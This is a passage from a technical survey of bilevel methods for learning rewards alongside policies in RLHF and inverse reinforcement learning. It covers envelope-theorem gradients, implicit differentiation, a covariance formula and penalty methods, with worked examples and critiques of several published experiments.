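*Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) adds the demonstration likelihood, weighted by w₁, to the usual Bradley-Terry likelihood on a fixed set of comparisons. Only the demonstration term has a lower-level problem. Each iteration first improves the policy by reinforcement learning on the current reward, then samples a response from the policy. The reward update then raises the scores of the demonstration and the preferred response and lowers those of the policy's sample and the rejected response.

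Their lemma for the demonstration gradient omits the factor 1/β, which appears in the worked softmax example in their appendix. With demonstrations alone, the omission only rescales the learning rate. In the joint objective, it changes the balance between the two kinds of data, because the effective weight on the demonstration likelihood becomes βw₁ instead of w₁.

Li and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models, a family of small open language models, with 10,000 demonstrations and either 5,000 or 10,000 comparisons from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. They scored the results with a separate reward model. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and averaged its scores on six standard benchmarks. One baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which substitutes β log(π/π_ref) for the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss and so trains the policy on comparisons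 without a separate reward model. A "direct" variant of their method is DPO with an added imitation loss on the demonstrations.

| Method | 1B model, 5,000 comparisons | 1B model, 10,000 comparisons | 7B model, benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.46 | 0.47 | 63.2% |
| RLHF | 0.71 | 0.90 | – |
| Direct variant | 0.75 | 0.80 | 64.3% |
| Joint method | 1.17 | 1.19 | 64.8% |

Li and colleagues use Zephyr-7b-beta, which scored 61.7%, as the RLHF model in their 7B comparison. But Zephyr's developers trained it with DPO, so the experiment has no ordinary RLHF baseline at that size.

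The direct variant uses the same two kinds of data as the joint method but has no inner problem. It comes within half a point of the joint method at 7B, which suggests most of the gain over DPO there came from adding demonstrations. At 1B the joint method is far ahead, but only the joint method generates fresh responses throughout training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the demonstration gradient. The learned reward model also improved, from 71.2% to 72.6% on a benchmark for reward models. Nearly all of this improvement came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%, while both chat categories fell slightly.

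Later work keeps the alternating structure. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends reward models built from demonstrations for tasks that lack a checkable answer. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the idea to reasoning, with a reward model that scores individual tokens. Its method alternates reward and policy updates because solving the bilevel problem directly takes too much computation for a language model.

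### A policy that lags behind the reward

None of these methods finds the optimal policy before each reward update, so the cancellation is only approximate. Li and colleagues sample from the current policy, as do Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, who take one policy step for each reward step.

The penalised value of a policy π falls short of the optimum by δ = β · KL(π ‖ π_φ). Pinsker's inequality limits how far two distributions can differ for a given KL divergence, so δ also limits the error in the gradient. If a component of the reward gradient varies by at most R between responses, its average under π differs from its average under π_φ by at most R√(δ/(2β)). With R = 1, β = 0.1 and a shortfall of only 0.01, the error could be as large as 0.22.

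Whether such errors affect the final result depends on how the policy lags. Suppose that in the two-response example the policy keeps its state between updates, and each policy step moves its log-odds of A halfway to the optimum. If φ and the log-odds both start at zero and the reward's learning rate is 1, the third reward update uses a slope of 0.21 instead of the correct 0.16. But as the reward settles, the policy catches up, and both converge to the correct solution, with φ = 1.39 and A chosen 80% of the time.

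The outcome is different if the developer restarts the policy from the reference before every reward update and always stops training it halfway. The reward stops changing once this half-trained policy picks A 80% of the time, which requires φ = 2.77. A policy that fully optimised the same reward would pick A 94% of the time. Stopping early has inflated the reward, and the developer may not notice until someone uses the reward to train another policy for longer.

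The convergence theorems cover a policy that keeps its state. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues let the policy adapt on a faster timescale than the reward and prove that on the order of 1/ε² updates to each suffice to reach an ε-approximate stationary point. Li and colleagues prove that over K iterations, with a suitably shrinking learning rate, the average gap in log-probability between the current and optimal policies and the average squared gradient of the objective both fall in proportion to 1/√K.

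These theorems assume a policy step that makes reliable progress towards π_φ. In the 7B experiment, Li and colleagues did not have the hardware for their usual reinforcement learning algorithm, so they scored several responses per prompt and ran DPO on the best and worst. DPO recovers π_φ when the winner of each pair is random with Bradley-Terry probabilities. If the higher-scoring response always wins, DPO keeps widening the gap between the two, so even a fully trained policy would differ from the π_φ needed for the reward gradient. Li and colleagues report the quality of the finished models but not the gradient error, so the size of this effect is unknown. A developer could estimate it by freezing the reward, training the policy further and measuring how much the average reward gradient changes.

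Another, deliberate departure from the exact gradient is to use a log-sigmoid loss on the score difference between a demonstration and a policy sample. Zeng, Viano and colleagues suggest this because, with the policy held fixed, the reward objective is linear in the scores and has no upper bound. In the example, with the policy fixed at an even split, the objective is 0.3φ, which grows without limit as φ increases, whereas the true log-likelihood peaks at φ = 1.39. The envelope theorem guarantees the slope only at the point where the policy is optimal, so the guarantee doesn't extend to many reward steps against the same samples.

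This makes the reward update stable but changes the solution. The log-sigmoid loss treats the demonstration as the winner of a comparison, and for a fixed policy it is lowest when the score difference between A and B equals the experts' log-odds of A minus the policy's. With a fully optimised policy and β = 1, both updates stop when the policy's log-odds are half the experts', so the policy picks A 67% of the time instead of the experts' 80%. With β = 0.1, it picks A 78% of the time.

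| Reward training, β = 1 | φ at rest | Policy in training picks A | Optimal policy for φ picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 1.39 | 80% | 80% |
| Policy restarted each time and stopped halfway | 2.77 | 80% | 94% |
| Log-sigmoid loss, policy fully optimised | 0.69 | 67% | 67% |

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Zeng, Viano and colleagues also cover, avoids this shift. It penalises the policy for moving away from its previous version rather than from a fixed reference, so training stops changing the policy only when the policy matches the demonstrations.

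### Rewards fitted against the policy's best value

A reward model fitted to a limited set of comparisons can give high scores to responses that nobody judged, and a policy trained on it will find them. One remedy is to build caution into the reward fit. Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, add a multiple of the optimal penalised value to the Bradley-Terry loss:

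minimise ℓ(φ) + α · V(φ),

where ℓ is the loss on the comparisons, V(φ) is V_φ(x) averaged over prompts, and α is positive. Among rewards that fit the data about equally well, this picks one that promises the policy less. When developers can still collect comparisons, Mei and colleagues flip the sign of α. The fit then favours rewards that promise more, which encourages the policy to try responses it knows little about.

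V is the policy's own objective, so the envelope theorem applies directly. The gradient is ∇ℓ plus α times the average reward gradient under the optimal policy, or ∇ℓ minus the same term in the optimistic case.

The objective needs one repair before it makes sense. Adding a constant to every score leaves ℓ unchanged and shifts V by the same constant, so a program could lower the pessimistic objective forever by lowering all scores together. Mei and colleagues prevent this by requiring the average reward under a fixed calibration policy to be zero. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, subtract the average reward of a fixed baseline policy instead. The subtraction changes the extra term in the gradient to

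α · (average of ∇r_φ under π_φ − average of ∇r_φ under the baseline).

The baseline must not depend on φ. If it did, its response to the reward would add an indirect term, and the envelope theorem does not imply that this term vanishes.

Suppose the only data point is a comparison in which A beats B. Plain maximum likelihood raises φ without limit. With α = β = 1 and an even split as the baseline, the gradient is −(1 − p) + (p − 0.5), which is zero at p = 0.75, so the fit stops at φ = 1.10.

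Liu and colleagues recommend using the preferred responses in the data as the baseline. By the formula for log π_φ, the value minus the average reward of those responses equals −β times their average log-probability under π_φ, plus a constant. Pessimism about the reward is therefore the same as an imitation loss on the preferred responses. Its gradient is the negative of the demonstration gradient from inverse reinforcement learning, because the loss is minimised. Li and colleagues note that the direct variant of their joint method has the same form.

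Liu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with three responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contain a single comparison, in which a beats b. DPO's loss is lowest whenever b has probability zero, however the policy splits the rest between a and c, so the policy can put half its probability on c, the worst response. Adding a term that rewards the log-probability of a makes the policy put all its probability on a.

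In practice, both methods avoid computing the optimal value, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies as an apparent computational obstacle. They write the reward in terms of its optimal policy, as DPO does, and train the policy directly on the resulting loss. This requires no inner loop, so there is no error from a partly optimised policy. The approximate cancellation matters only for developers who keep a separate reward model.

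Mei and colleagues tried both signs in simulations averaged over 50 runs. With a fixed dataset, the pessimistic fit came consistently closer to the best possible policy than plain maximum likelihood did. With fresh data, the optimistic fit did slightly worse during the first 100 rounds and better in the long run.

### Where the order of the two levels matters

The envelope gradient solves the problem of choosing a reward to minimise the objective's maximum over policies. Liu and colleagues' theoretical guarantee is for a different problem, choosing the policy that does best against the worst plausible reward. To apply the guarantee to the first problem, they have to exchange the minimum and the maximum.

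The exchange can fail when the set of possible rewards has gaps. Suppose the comparisons between A and B are evenly split, and the reward model can represent only φ = 1 and φ = −1. The baseline policy chooses each response half the time, β = 0.1, and we leave out the data loss because it is the same for both rewards. For either reward, the optimal policy chooses one response almost always and has a value of 0.43. Under the other reward, the same policy has a value of −0.57. A policy that splits evenly has a value of 0 under both, so it does better in the worst case, but it is not optimal for either reward. If the reward model could also represent every φ between −1 and 1, minimising over rewards would select φ = 0, and both orders would give the evenly split policy.

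Liu and colleagues prove the exchange for a compact set of rewards on which the objective is convex or behaves enough like a convex function. Rewards that are linear in fixed features qualify if their weights range over a closed, bounded and convex set. The KL penalty then ensures that the optimal policy for the selected reward also solves the worst-case problem. A neural network of fixed size generally does not represent a convex set of rewards. The envelope gradient is still exact for such a network, but the resulting policy may lack the worst-case guarantee.

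The optimistic version needs no exchange because the reward and the policy are both chosen to increase the value, so a developer can treat it as a single minimisation over both.

### Fine-tuning on responses that pass a check

In *Beyond Human Data* (2023), Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues study a training loop called ReST-EM. In each round, the policy generates many solutions to each problem, a program discards the incorrect ones, and the developer fine-tunes the policy on the rest. Expert iteration is an older, related method that uses search to find good responses for the policy to imitate. The selected responses depend on the policy's parameters θ, but fine-tuning treats them as fixed text.

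Let c(y) be 1 if a response passes the check and 0 otherwise, and let P(θ) be the probability that the policy passes. For any distribution q over passing responses,

log P(θ) ≥ Σ q(y) · log(π_θ(y)/q(y)).

The gap between log P(θ) and its lower bound is KL(q ‖ q*), where q*(y) = π_θ(y)c(y)/P(θ) is the distribution of the policy's own accepted responses. So q* maximises the bound, and there the bound equals log P. The envelope theorem applies here too, although the selection is a distribution over responses instead of a policy. The gradient of log P is therefore the gradient of the bound with q* held fixed, which is the average of ∇log π_θ(y) over accepted responses. The first gradient step of fine-tuning on those responses uses this same gradient. Alternating between finding the best q and improving θ with q fixed is called expectation-maximisation.

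With several problems, the weighting of accepted solutions determines the training objective. If each problem's accepted solutions have a total weight of one, the gradient is that of the average log success probability. If all accepted solutions are pooled with equal weight, easy problems contribute more, and the gradient is that of the average success probability. Singh and colleagues generate 32 solutions per mathematics problem and keep at most 10 correct ones, which falls between the two. Without the cap, a problem that the policy solves 90% of the time would outweigh one it solves 10% of the time by about nine to one. The cap reduces that ratio to about three to one.

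The argument requires a fixed checker. Singh and colleagues meet this condition by checking mathematics against reference answers and code against test cases. If the checker is instead trained, and accepts y with probability c_φ(y), holding the accepted responses fixed still gives the exact gradient of log P with respect to φ. However, following that gradient trains the checker to accept responses more often, whether or not they are correct.

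A developer presumably wants the accepted responses to be good, but q* does not maximise their quality. In the two-response example, suppose the policy chooses A and B equally often and the checker accepts each half the time. Raising the log-odds of accepting A increases the average quality of accepted responses at a rate of 0.125, and raising the log-odds of accepting B reduces it at the same rate. The direct term is zero in both cases, because the checker affects quality only through the selection. Either change raises log P at a rate of 0.25.

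The samples must also come from the current policy. After the first gradient step, the stored responses belong to an older policy, and the bound no longer equals log P. If the two policies differ enough, training on correct responses can even lower the success rate. Suppose a problem has two correct responses, C and D, and the old policy only ever found D. The current policy picks C with probability 0.89, D with 0.01 and a wrong answer with 0.10. If the policy has a separate adjustable score for each response, a small gradient step on the stored copies of D takes more probability from C than it adds to D, so the wrong answer becomes more likely. Training to completion would fix this by moving all the probability to D, but stopping partway can leave the success rate lower than before.

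Singh and colleagues compared training on samples from the original PaLM 2-L model with drawing new samples each round, using a benchmark of competition mathematics. One round of fine-tuning on three times as many solutions from the original model gave 40.3% accuracy. Drawing new samples each round, their usual procedure, gave 41% in the second round and 41.9% in the third. The gap is small, and in another test accuracy dipped slightly when they doubled the training questions from 2,000 to 4,000, which they said might be due to variance in fine-tuning.

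Fresh samples probably helped ReST-EM because the improved model solved more problems or wrote better solutions. An exact first gradient cannot explain the advantage. ReST-EM starts every fine-tuning phase from the original model, because this transfers better to other tasks, so from the second round on, the samples come from a different policy than the one training starts with.

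## Implicit differentiation of the optimal policy

Developers often judge the finished policy by something other than the reward it maximises, such as people's ratings, a stricter reward model or the true quality of its responses. The envelope theorem then no longer applies, so the gradient has to include how the policy changes with the reward. Implicit differentiation computes this change from the equation that the optimal policy satisfies. It doesn't need a formula for the policy or a record of the training steps that produced it.

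### Differentiating the optimality condition

Let θ be the policy's parameters, J(θ, φ) the lower-level objective and G(θ, φ) the upper-level objective. The best policy parameters for a given reward are θ*(φ). If J is smooth and has its maximum at a finite θ, its slope in θ is zero there:

∇_θ J(θ*(φ), φ) = 0.

This holds for every φ, so the derivative of the left side with respect to φ is also zero. Since φ acts both explicitly and through θ*, the chain rule gives

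∇²_θφ J + ∇²_θθ J · (dθ*/dφ) = 0.

The mixed derivative ∇²_θφ J measures how a change in the reward tilts the objective at the old optimum. The Hessian ∇²_θθ J, the matrix of second derivatives in θ, measures how the objective curves there. If the Hessian is invertible, solving for the change in the optimum gives the implicit function formula,

dθ*/dφ = −(∇²_θθ J)⁻¹ ∇²_θφ J.

The optimum moves a long way if the reward tilts the objective strongly or if the objective is nearly flat around its maximum. Substituting the formula into the total derivative of G gives

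hypergradient = ∂G/∂φ − (∇²_θφ J)ᵀ (∇²_θθ J)⁻¹ ∂G/∂θ,

where ᵀ denotes the transpose.

In the two-response example, let θ be the log-odds of A, so that p = σ(θ). The derivative of the penalised reward with respect to θ is p(1 − p)(φ − βθ), which is zero at θ* = φ/β. At that point, the mixed derivative in θ and φ is p(1 − p) and the second derivative in θ is −βp(1 − p), so dθ*/dφ = 1/β. Since dp/dθ = p(1 − p), the derivative of expected true quality with respect to φ is p(1 − p)/β, which is 0.25 at φ = 0 and β = 1, as before.

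The Hessian of a network with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, too many to store, so implicit solvers avoid building it. They solve the linear system ∇²_θθ J · v = ∂G/∂θ for a single vector v, then multiply v by the mixed derivatives. The conjugate gradient method solves this system using only Hessian-vector products, which automatic differentiation can compute without the full matrix. The method relies on the objective curving downwards in every direction, which may not be true of a half-trained policy.

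Benechehab and colleagues used a conjugate gradient solver for their two-level problem, in which the outer level optimizes the reward so that the trained model fits the data best. In a test on synthetic Gaussian data, the model was a neural network and the reward had one trainable parameter, the weight on squared error. They ran 100 outer steps with 50 inner steps each. The weight started at 1 and settled near the optimum from their closed-form analysis.

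They also trained models to predict the next state of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, from three datasets. With a plain squared-distance reward, the negative log-likelihood was 5.28, 7.96 and 4.20 (lower is better). Rewards found by implicit differentiation reduced it to 2.08, 2.32 and 2.08, with almost no change in squared error. Models trained directly on the likelihood scored between 0.47 and 0.73, but had two to three times the squared error. A developer who wants only a high likelihood therefore does not need the two-level method.

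### A covariance formula for KL-penalised policies

With a KL penalty, the optimal policy has a closed form, so differentiating it does not require the Hessian. Its score function, which also appears in the demonstration gradient, is the response's reward gradient minus the policy's average reward gradient, all divided by β.

Let u(y) be the quality that the upper level assigns to response y. When φ changes, the policy's average quality changes at a rate equal to the average of u times the score function. Therefore

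indirect term = (1/β) · Cov(u(y), ∇r_φ(x, y)), with y drawn from π_φ.

The covariance is the average product of the two quantities' deviations from their means. Increasing a reward parameter improves the policy if it raises the scores of better-than-average responses more than those of worse-than-average ones.

The implicit function formula gives the same result. Suppose the policy has a separate logit, an unnormalised log-probability, for each response. Let C be the matrix with π_i(1 − π_i) on the diagonal and −π_iπ_j elsewhere. The mixed derivative is C times the reward gradients, and the Hessian at the optimum is −βC. The two Cs cancel, leaving a factor of 1/β.

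The covariance formula also shows why the indirect term vanishes for the optimal penalised value. At the optimum, r_φ − β log(π_φ/π_ref) is the same for every response, so its covariance with any other quantity is zero. For the raw reward at φ = 1 and β = 1, the covariance is 0.20, which is the difference between the full slope of 0.93 and the direct slope of 0.73.

For true quality in the two-response example, u and the reward gradient are both 1 for A and 0 for B, so their covariance is p(1 − p).

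| φ | β | Probability of A | Covariance | Slope of true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.00045 |

### Steep near ties, flat elsewhere

As β shrinks, the factor 1/β in the formula grows, but the covariance falls toward zero wherever one response has a clear lead, because the policy rarely picks any other. Near a tie, the policy still picks both responses, so the covariance stays large and the gradient explodes.

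Weakening the penalty does not change the total gain. For every β, p rises from 0 to 1 as φ goes from very negative to very positive, so the area under the slope curve is 1. Half of the rise occurs where φ is within 1.1β of zero. With β = 0.1, this range is −0.11 to 0.11, and the curve flattens outside it.

This makes training difficult even when the gradient is exact. Suppose φ starts at −1, where the policy prefers the worse response, and the learning rate is 1. With β = 1, gradient ascent takes five steps to bring φ past zero. With β = 0.1, it takes more than 200, and the last step overshoots because the slope has grown from 0.00045 to more than 2.

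Sampling adds a further problem. At φ = 1 and β = 0.1, only about one in 220 batches of 100 responses contains a B. The other batches give an estimated covariance of exactly zero, so their updates are useless. A batch with a single B gives a slope of about 0.1, which is more than 200 times too large. The estimates are right only on average over many batches.

The formula also assumes that the policy has reached its optimum. Suppose training stops at p = 0.9 with φ = 1 and β = 0.1. The policy has 93% of the optimal penalised value, but its covariance gives a slope of 0.9, about 2,000 times the slope for the optimal policy.

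### PARL's derivation and experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues applied the implicit function formula to RLHF in PARL, where the upper level compares trajectories (sequences of states and actions). The formula supplies the indirect term that they say earlier RLHF omits when refitting the reward.

In each round, their algorithm, A-PARL, improves the policy with K gradient steps on the current reward. It then computes the Hessian and mixed derivatives at the resulting policy as if that policy were optimal, and uses them to approximate the hypergradient for one reward update. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the average squared hypergradient over T rounds falls in proportion to 1/T. The proof assumes exact derivatives, but an implementation has to estimate them from samples.

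They tested A-PARL on three simulated robot tasks: Walker, in which a two-legged robot learns to walk, and DoorOpen and ButtonPress, in which a robot arm manipulates objects. Simulated teachers compared pairs of trajectories using the true reward, with some mistakes and short-sighted choices added deliberately. The baselines were PEBBLE, an earlier method that alternates between reward and policy training, and PEBBLE combined with SURF, which adds unlabelled data and data augmentation.

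On average over five random seeds, A-PARL performed nearly as well as an agent trained on the true reward and needed up to 63% fewer samples than the existing methods. After 500,000 environment steps on DoorOpen, the arm trained with A-PARL opened the door, while the arm trained with PEBBLE got stuck. The main comparison has no version of A-PARL with only the indirect term removed, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from that term.

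The printed formula for the Hessian is also wrong. It averages the reward times the second derivative of the log-probability, but omits the reward times the outer product of the score function with itself. In the two-response example with φ = 1, p = 0.5 and no penalty, the second derivative of the expected reward in θ is zero, but the printed formula gives −0.125.

The missing term also matters because adding a constant to every reward changes the printed Hessian but not the true one. Comparisons cannot determine that constant, so a hypergradient computed from the printed formula would depend on an arbitrary choice.

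### Softmax policies without regularisation

A-PARL's convergence theorem assumes that the lower-level problem has a unique optimum and that the eigenvalues of its Hessian stay a fixed distance from zero. In PARL's version of RLHF, the lower level maximises reward with no KL penalty or entropy bonus. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest softmax policies as one way to get a unique optimum.

The two-response policy is a softmax policy, and without a penalty it violates the assumption. Its expected reward is φσ(θ). If φ is positive, this rises toward φ as θ grows but never reaches it, so no finite θ satisfies the first-order condition. If φ is zero, every θ is optimal. The second derivative in θ is φp(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is zero at p = 0.5 and approaches zero as the policy becomes certain of A.

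A program can still evaluate the implicit function formula at a partly trained policy, but the result may be meaningless. With φ = 1 and p = 0.6, the formula gives a slope of 1.2 for the probability of A. With p = 0.4 it gives −1.2, and at p = 0.5 it divides by zero. Without a penalty, the optimal policy chooses A for every positive φ, so the correct slope is zero.

The theorem also assumes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared gradient to be at least a fixed positive multiple of the value gap, the difference between the optimal value and the policy's value. A policy therefore can't be far from optimal where the gradient is nearly zero. Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025) point out in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity* that researchers have established only a weaker, non-uniform version for these problems, in which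 the multiple depends on the policy. In the two-response example, the squared gradient is φp²(1 − p) times the value gap. That multiple shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1, so no fixed positive multiple works for all policies.

A positive β makes the optimal policy unique, but its parameters may not be. If a policy has one logit per response, adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue no matter how strong the penalty is. Neural networks have many more such redundancies.

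Developers often handle a singular Hessian with damping, which adds a small number to the curvature before inverting it. Damping can badly distort the result when the true curvature is small. In the two-response example at φ = 1 and β = 0.1, the curvature is 0.0000045, so damping of 0.001 reduces the computed change in log-odds per unit of φ from 10 to 0.045.

Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by adding an entropy bonus and differentiating the optimal policy's probabilities, which are unique even when its parameters are not. The covariance formula has the same advantage, and neither approach needs a Hessian.

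### Decisions over many steps

The covariance formula is complete if a language model's whole response counts as one choice. For an agent that acts, observes the result and acts again, the formula is longer because each action also affects the situations that follow.

Kudo, Tanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, derive it for a leader that sets φ and a follower that learns the optimal policy. The parameters φ can change the follower's rewards or its environment. The follower maximises its discounted reward plus an entropy bonus with weight β. Let Q(s, b) be the value the follower can expect after taking action b in state s and acting optimally from then on. Its optimal policy picks b with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, b)/β). This is the same form as before, with long-run value in place of immediate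 reward, and

indirect term = average over trajectories of Σ_t γᵗ · B(s_t, b_t) · ∇Q(s_t, b_t)/β.

Here γ is the leader's discount factor and ∇Q is the gradient of Q with respect to φ. The benefit B is how much better the leader can expect to do after this action than after the follower's average action in the same state. Kudo and colleagues call this expression the guiding term, and in later work some of them call it the influence term.

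Yang and colleagues prove that if φ changes only the rewards, ∇Q is the expected discounted sum of reward gradients from the current step onwards. The follower's later choices add no further term because they already maximise Q. With a single step, the influence term reduces to the covariance formula. If φ also changes the environment, ∇Q gains a term for each later transition, equal to the value of the state the follower reaches times the gradient of the log-probability of reaching it.

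Subtracting the mean from either factor of a covariance gives the same result. HPGD, an earlier method by Thoma and colleagues, subtracts the mean of ∇Q. Estimating that mean requires several trajectories that start in the same state with different actions, which are hard to get when there are many states. Kudo and colleagues instead subtract the mean of the leader's return, which requires only a model that predicts the return, a single number. The two gradients have the same expected value, but Kudo and colleagues can estimate theirs from ordinary interaction data.

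Kudo and colleagues tested this in Four-Rooms, a grid of 104 cells in which the follower walks to a goal. The leader gains when the follower passes through a target cell. It can place penalties in other cells to steer the follower toward the target, but doing so lowers its own reward. Their method did better than all the baselines with β between 0.001 and 0.005 and batches of 100 trajectories. At β = 0.001, a method using only the direct term got stuck placing no penalties, as did HPGD when it was limited to ordinary interaction data.

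The direct term includes the cost of the penalties but not their benefit, which comes only when the follower changes route. A method that omits the influence term, or estimates it badly, therefore learns to remove the penalties. HPGD's estimates get worse as β shrinks because the follower then rarely tries a second action in the same state.

The direct term is more useful when the two objectives agree. In a building with four temperature zones, the leader set insulation and airflow while the follower ran the heating and cooling. Both benefited from stable temperatures. Training with the direct term alone improved the leader's return steadily, although the full hypergradient reached a better result in fewer steps.

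In a small game with conflicting interests, the leader earned a reward whenever the follower entered a certain state. The leader could then either let the follower collect a prize or turn it back with a penalty, and preferred to turn it back. With the full hypergradient, the leader allowed the prize 53% of the time and the follower almost always entered the state. With only the direct term, the leader allowed the prize about 40% of the time and the follower entered only 47% of the time.

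Yang and colleagues applied their version of the hypergradient to learning from preferences on three Atari games and three simulated robot tasks. Each bilevel method collected 3,000 pairs of trajectories. On all six tasks, their method had a higher average return than the standard alternation between reward and policy training. On the game BeamRider, it scored about 8,460, compared with 6,125 for the standard alternation and 9,780 for an agent trained on the true reward. These averages are over five seeds, and the spread for their method on BeamRider was about 2,000 points.

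On the same game, the reward model from the standard alternation predicted about 85% of preferences correctly, while Yang and colleagues' model predicted about 54%, little better than chance. They attribute their better policy to the indirect term, which they think steers the reward model towards rewards that are useful for training. This does not explain why the model predicted preferences so poorly when the upper-level objective is to predict them. Their policy may have produced pairs that were harder to tell apart. The experiment is good evidence that the resulting policies were better, but not that the hypergradient optimised its stated objective better.

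### Rewards inferred from behaviour

The influence term depends on the follower's reward, which the leader may not know. Inverse reinforcement learning can infer a reward from the follower's behaviour, but many rewards explain the same behaviour. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo et al., 2026) shows that this ambiguity can bias the hypergradient.

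The ambiguity comes from potential-based shaping, which assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state and adds γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) to the reward, where s′ is the next state and γ is now the follower's discount factor. Along a trajectory, these additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which no action can change. The optimal policy therefore stays the same, but the value of each state falls by Φ(s). If φ changes the environment, ∇Q contains those state values, so the error carries over into the influence term.

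For example, suppose a follower can either stay, which is worth 0, or go. Going leads to a state worth 1 with probability φ and to a state worth 0 otherwise, so it is worth φ. At φ = 0.5, an observer could explain the same behaviour with a bonus of 1 for going and a value of −1 for the good state. Going would then be worth 1 − φ, which is also 0.5. But if the leader raises φ, the follower will go more often, whereas an observer using the inferred reward would expect it to go less often. With β = 1, the slope of the probability of going with respect to φ is 0.235 under the true reward and −0.235 under the inferred one.

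This problem does not arise when φ changes only the reward and the developer knows how φ changes it, as with a reward model in ordinary RLHF. The gradient ∇Q then contains reward gradients but no state values. Adding a constant to every response's score also leaves the single-choice covariance formula unchanged, because subtracting the mean removes the constant.

Observing the follower in a second environment can resolve the ambiguity. In the example, the two explanations agree at φ = 0.5, but at φ = 0.6 the follower goes 65% of the time under the true reward and 60% under the inferred one. The leader already changes the environment with every update, so it needs no extra steps to get these observations. Kusaka and colleagues prove that combining the inferred rewards across sufficiently varied environments recovers the true reward up to a constant, which does not affect the hypergradient.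 They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the follower is optimal.

Their algorithm combines the estimates by solving a linear system. Each round provides information only about the reward weights that influenced the follower's choices in that environment. With limited data, noise makes the round seem to provide a little information about other directions in the space of reward weights, so the algorithm discards directions with very little apparent information.

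They checked the bias in a synthetic problem with two states, where the follower's true reward was zero and the best value of the leader's parameter was 0.5. Starting from 0.25, the parameter moved to 0.5 with the combined estimates, but to a suboptimal value with a single inferred reward.

In a game resembling Kudo and colleagues' example, their method and an oracle with the true reward both learned to keep the follower cooperating. A version without the influence term drove the follower away. The inferred reward correlated only weakly with the true one, mainly because the follower seldom visited some states, but the hypergradient's direction stayed close to the oracle's.

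A harder test used a building with eight zones, where the zone that mattered most to the follower had no heating or cooling of its own. Gradients computed from a single inferred reward had norms of around 10⁷ and gave poor results. The oracle's gradients reached about 10³, while those from the combined estimates stayed around 10. This comparison does not separate the benefit of combining estimates from that of discarding uninformative directions, because the single-estimate version did neither.

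The combined estimates also led to a higher return than the oracle's exact gradient, although Kusaka and colleagues stress that their gradient was not more accurate. The steep true reward made the oracle's influence term so large that the other terms barely affected the update's direction, and the oracle settled in a poor local optimum. The inferred reward was smoother and kept the terms in balance. All methods limited the gradient's length to 1, but this shrinks every term equally, so it cannot restore the balance. Kusaka and colleagues also tried changing the oracle's learning rate, clipping and influence term scale, but no variant matched the combined estimates.

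## First-order methods that avoid the Hessian

Implicit differentiation with a conjugate gradient solver avoids storing the Hessian of the policy's objective, but each iteration still needs a Hessian-vector product. Reinforcement learning algorithms have to estimate the second derivatives in that product from sampled behaviour, which Zeng and colleagues describe as prohibitively demanding.

Sampling noise also biases the result, because the average of an inverse differs from the inverse of an average. In the two-response example at φ = 0 and β = 1, the curvature at the optimum has size 0.25, so its inverse is 4. An estimator that returns 0.15 half the time and 0.35 the other half averages 0.25, as it should, but its inverse averages 4.76. The bias is much larger when some estimates are near zero.

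The covariance formula needs no Hessian, but it assumes that the policy equals the closed-form optimum. Penalty methods use only first derivatives and also work when the policy network cannot represent that optimum.

### Replacing the inner problem with a penalty

Let J(π, φ) be the policy's objective, which is the average reward minus the KL penalty, and let V(φ) be its highest value. The developer wants to maximise an upper-level objective G(π, φ), but only over policies that are optimal for φ. A policy is optimal exactly when its optimality gap, V(φ) − J(π, φ), is zero. The penalty method allows a nonzero gap and charges for it at a rate λ:

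F_λ(φ) = max over π of [G(π, φ) − λ(V(φ) − J(π, φ))].

This charge is separate from the KL penalty, which stays inside J with its own weight β. Since V(φ) does not depend on π, it can move outside the maximum:

F_λ(φ) = max over π of [G(π, φ) + λJ(π, φ)] − λV(φ).

Both parts are now optimal values, so the envelope theorem applies to each. Let π_λ be the policy that attains the first maximum and π_φ the one that attains V(φ). Then

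∇F_λ = ∂G/∂φ at π_λ + λ · (average of ∇r_φ under π_λ − average of ∇r_φ under π_φ).

The first part is the direct term, evaluated at π_λ, and the second approximates the indirect term. If G is the average of a quality score u(y), then π_λ is the policy trained with the usual KL penalty on the reward r_φ + u/λ. One can therefore train two policies, sample from both and compare their average reward gradients.

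In the two-response example at φ = 0 and β = 1, the policy trained on the reward alone picks A with probability 0.5. With λ = 1, the second policy gets a bonus of 1 for A and picks it with probability 0.731. The reward gradient is 1 for A and 0 for B, so the estimated slope of true quality is 0.231. With λ = 10, the bonus is 0.1, the probability is 0.52498 and the estimate is 0.2498, close to the exact slope of 0.25.

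The penalty method adds quality u to the reward r_φ to measure how changes in φ affect the policy's average quality. The optimal value for the combined reward r_φ + εu has a derivative in ε equal to the policy's average quality and a derivative in φ equal to the average reward gradient. For a smooth function, the order of differentiation does not matter, so average quality changes with φ at the same rate as the average reward gradient changes with ε. The penalty method measures the second rate with a step of ε = 1/λ.

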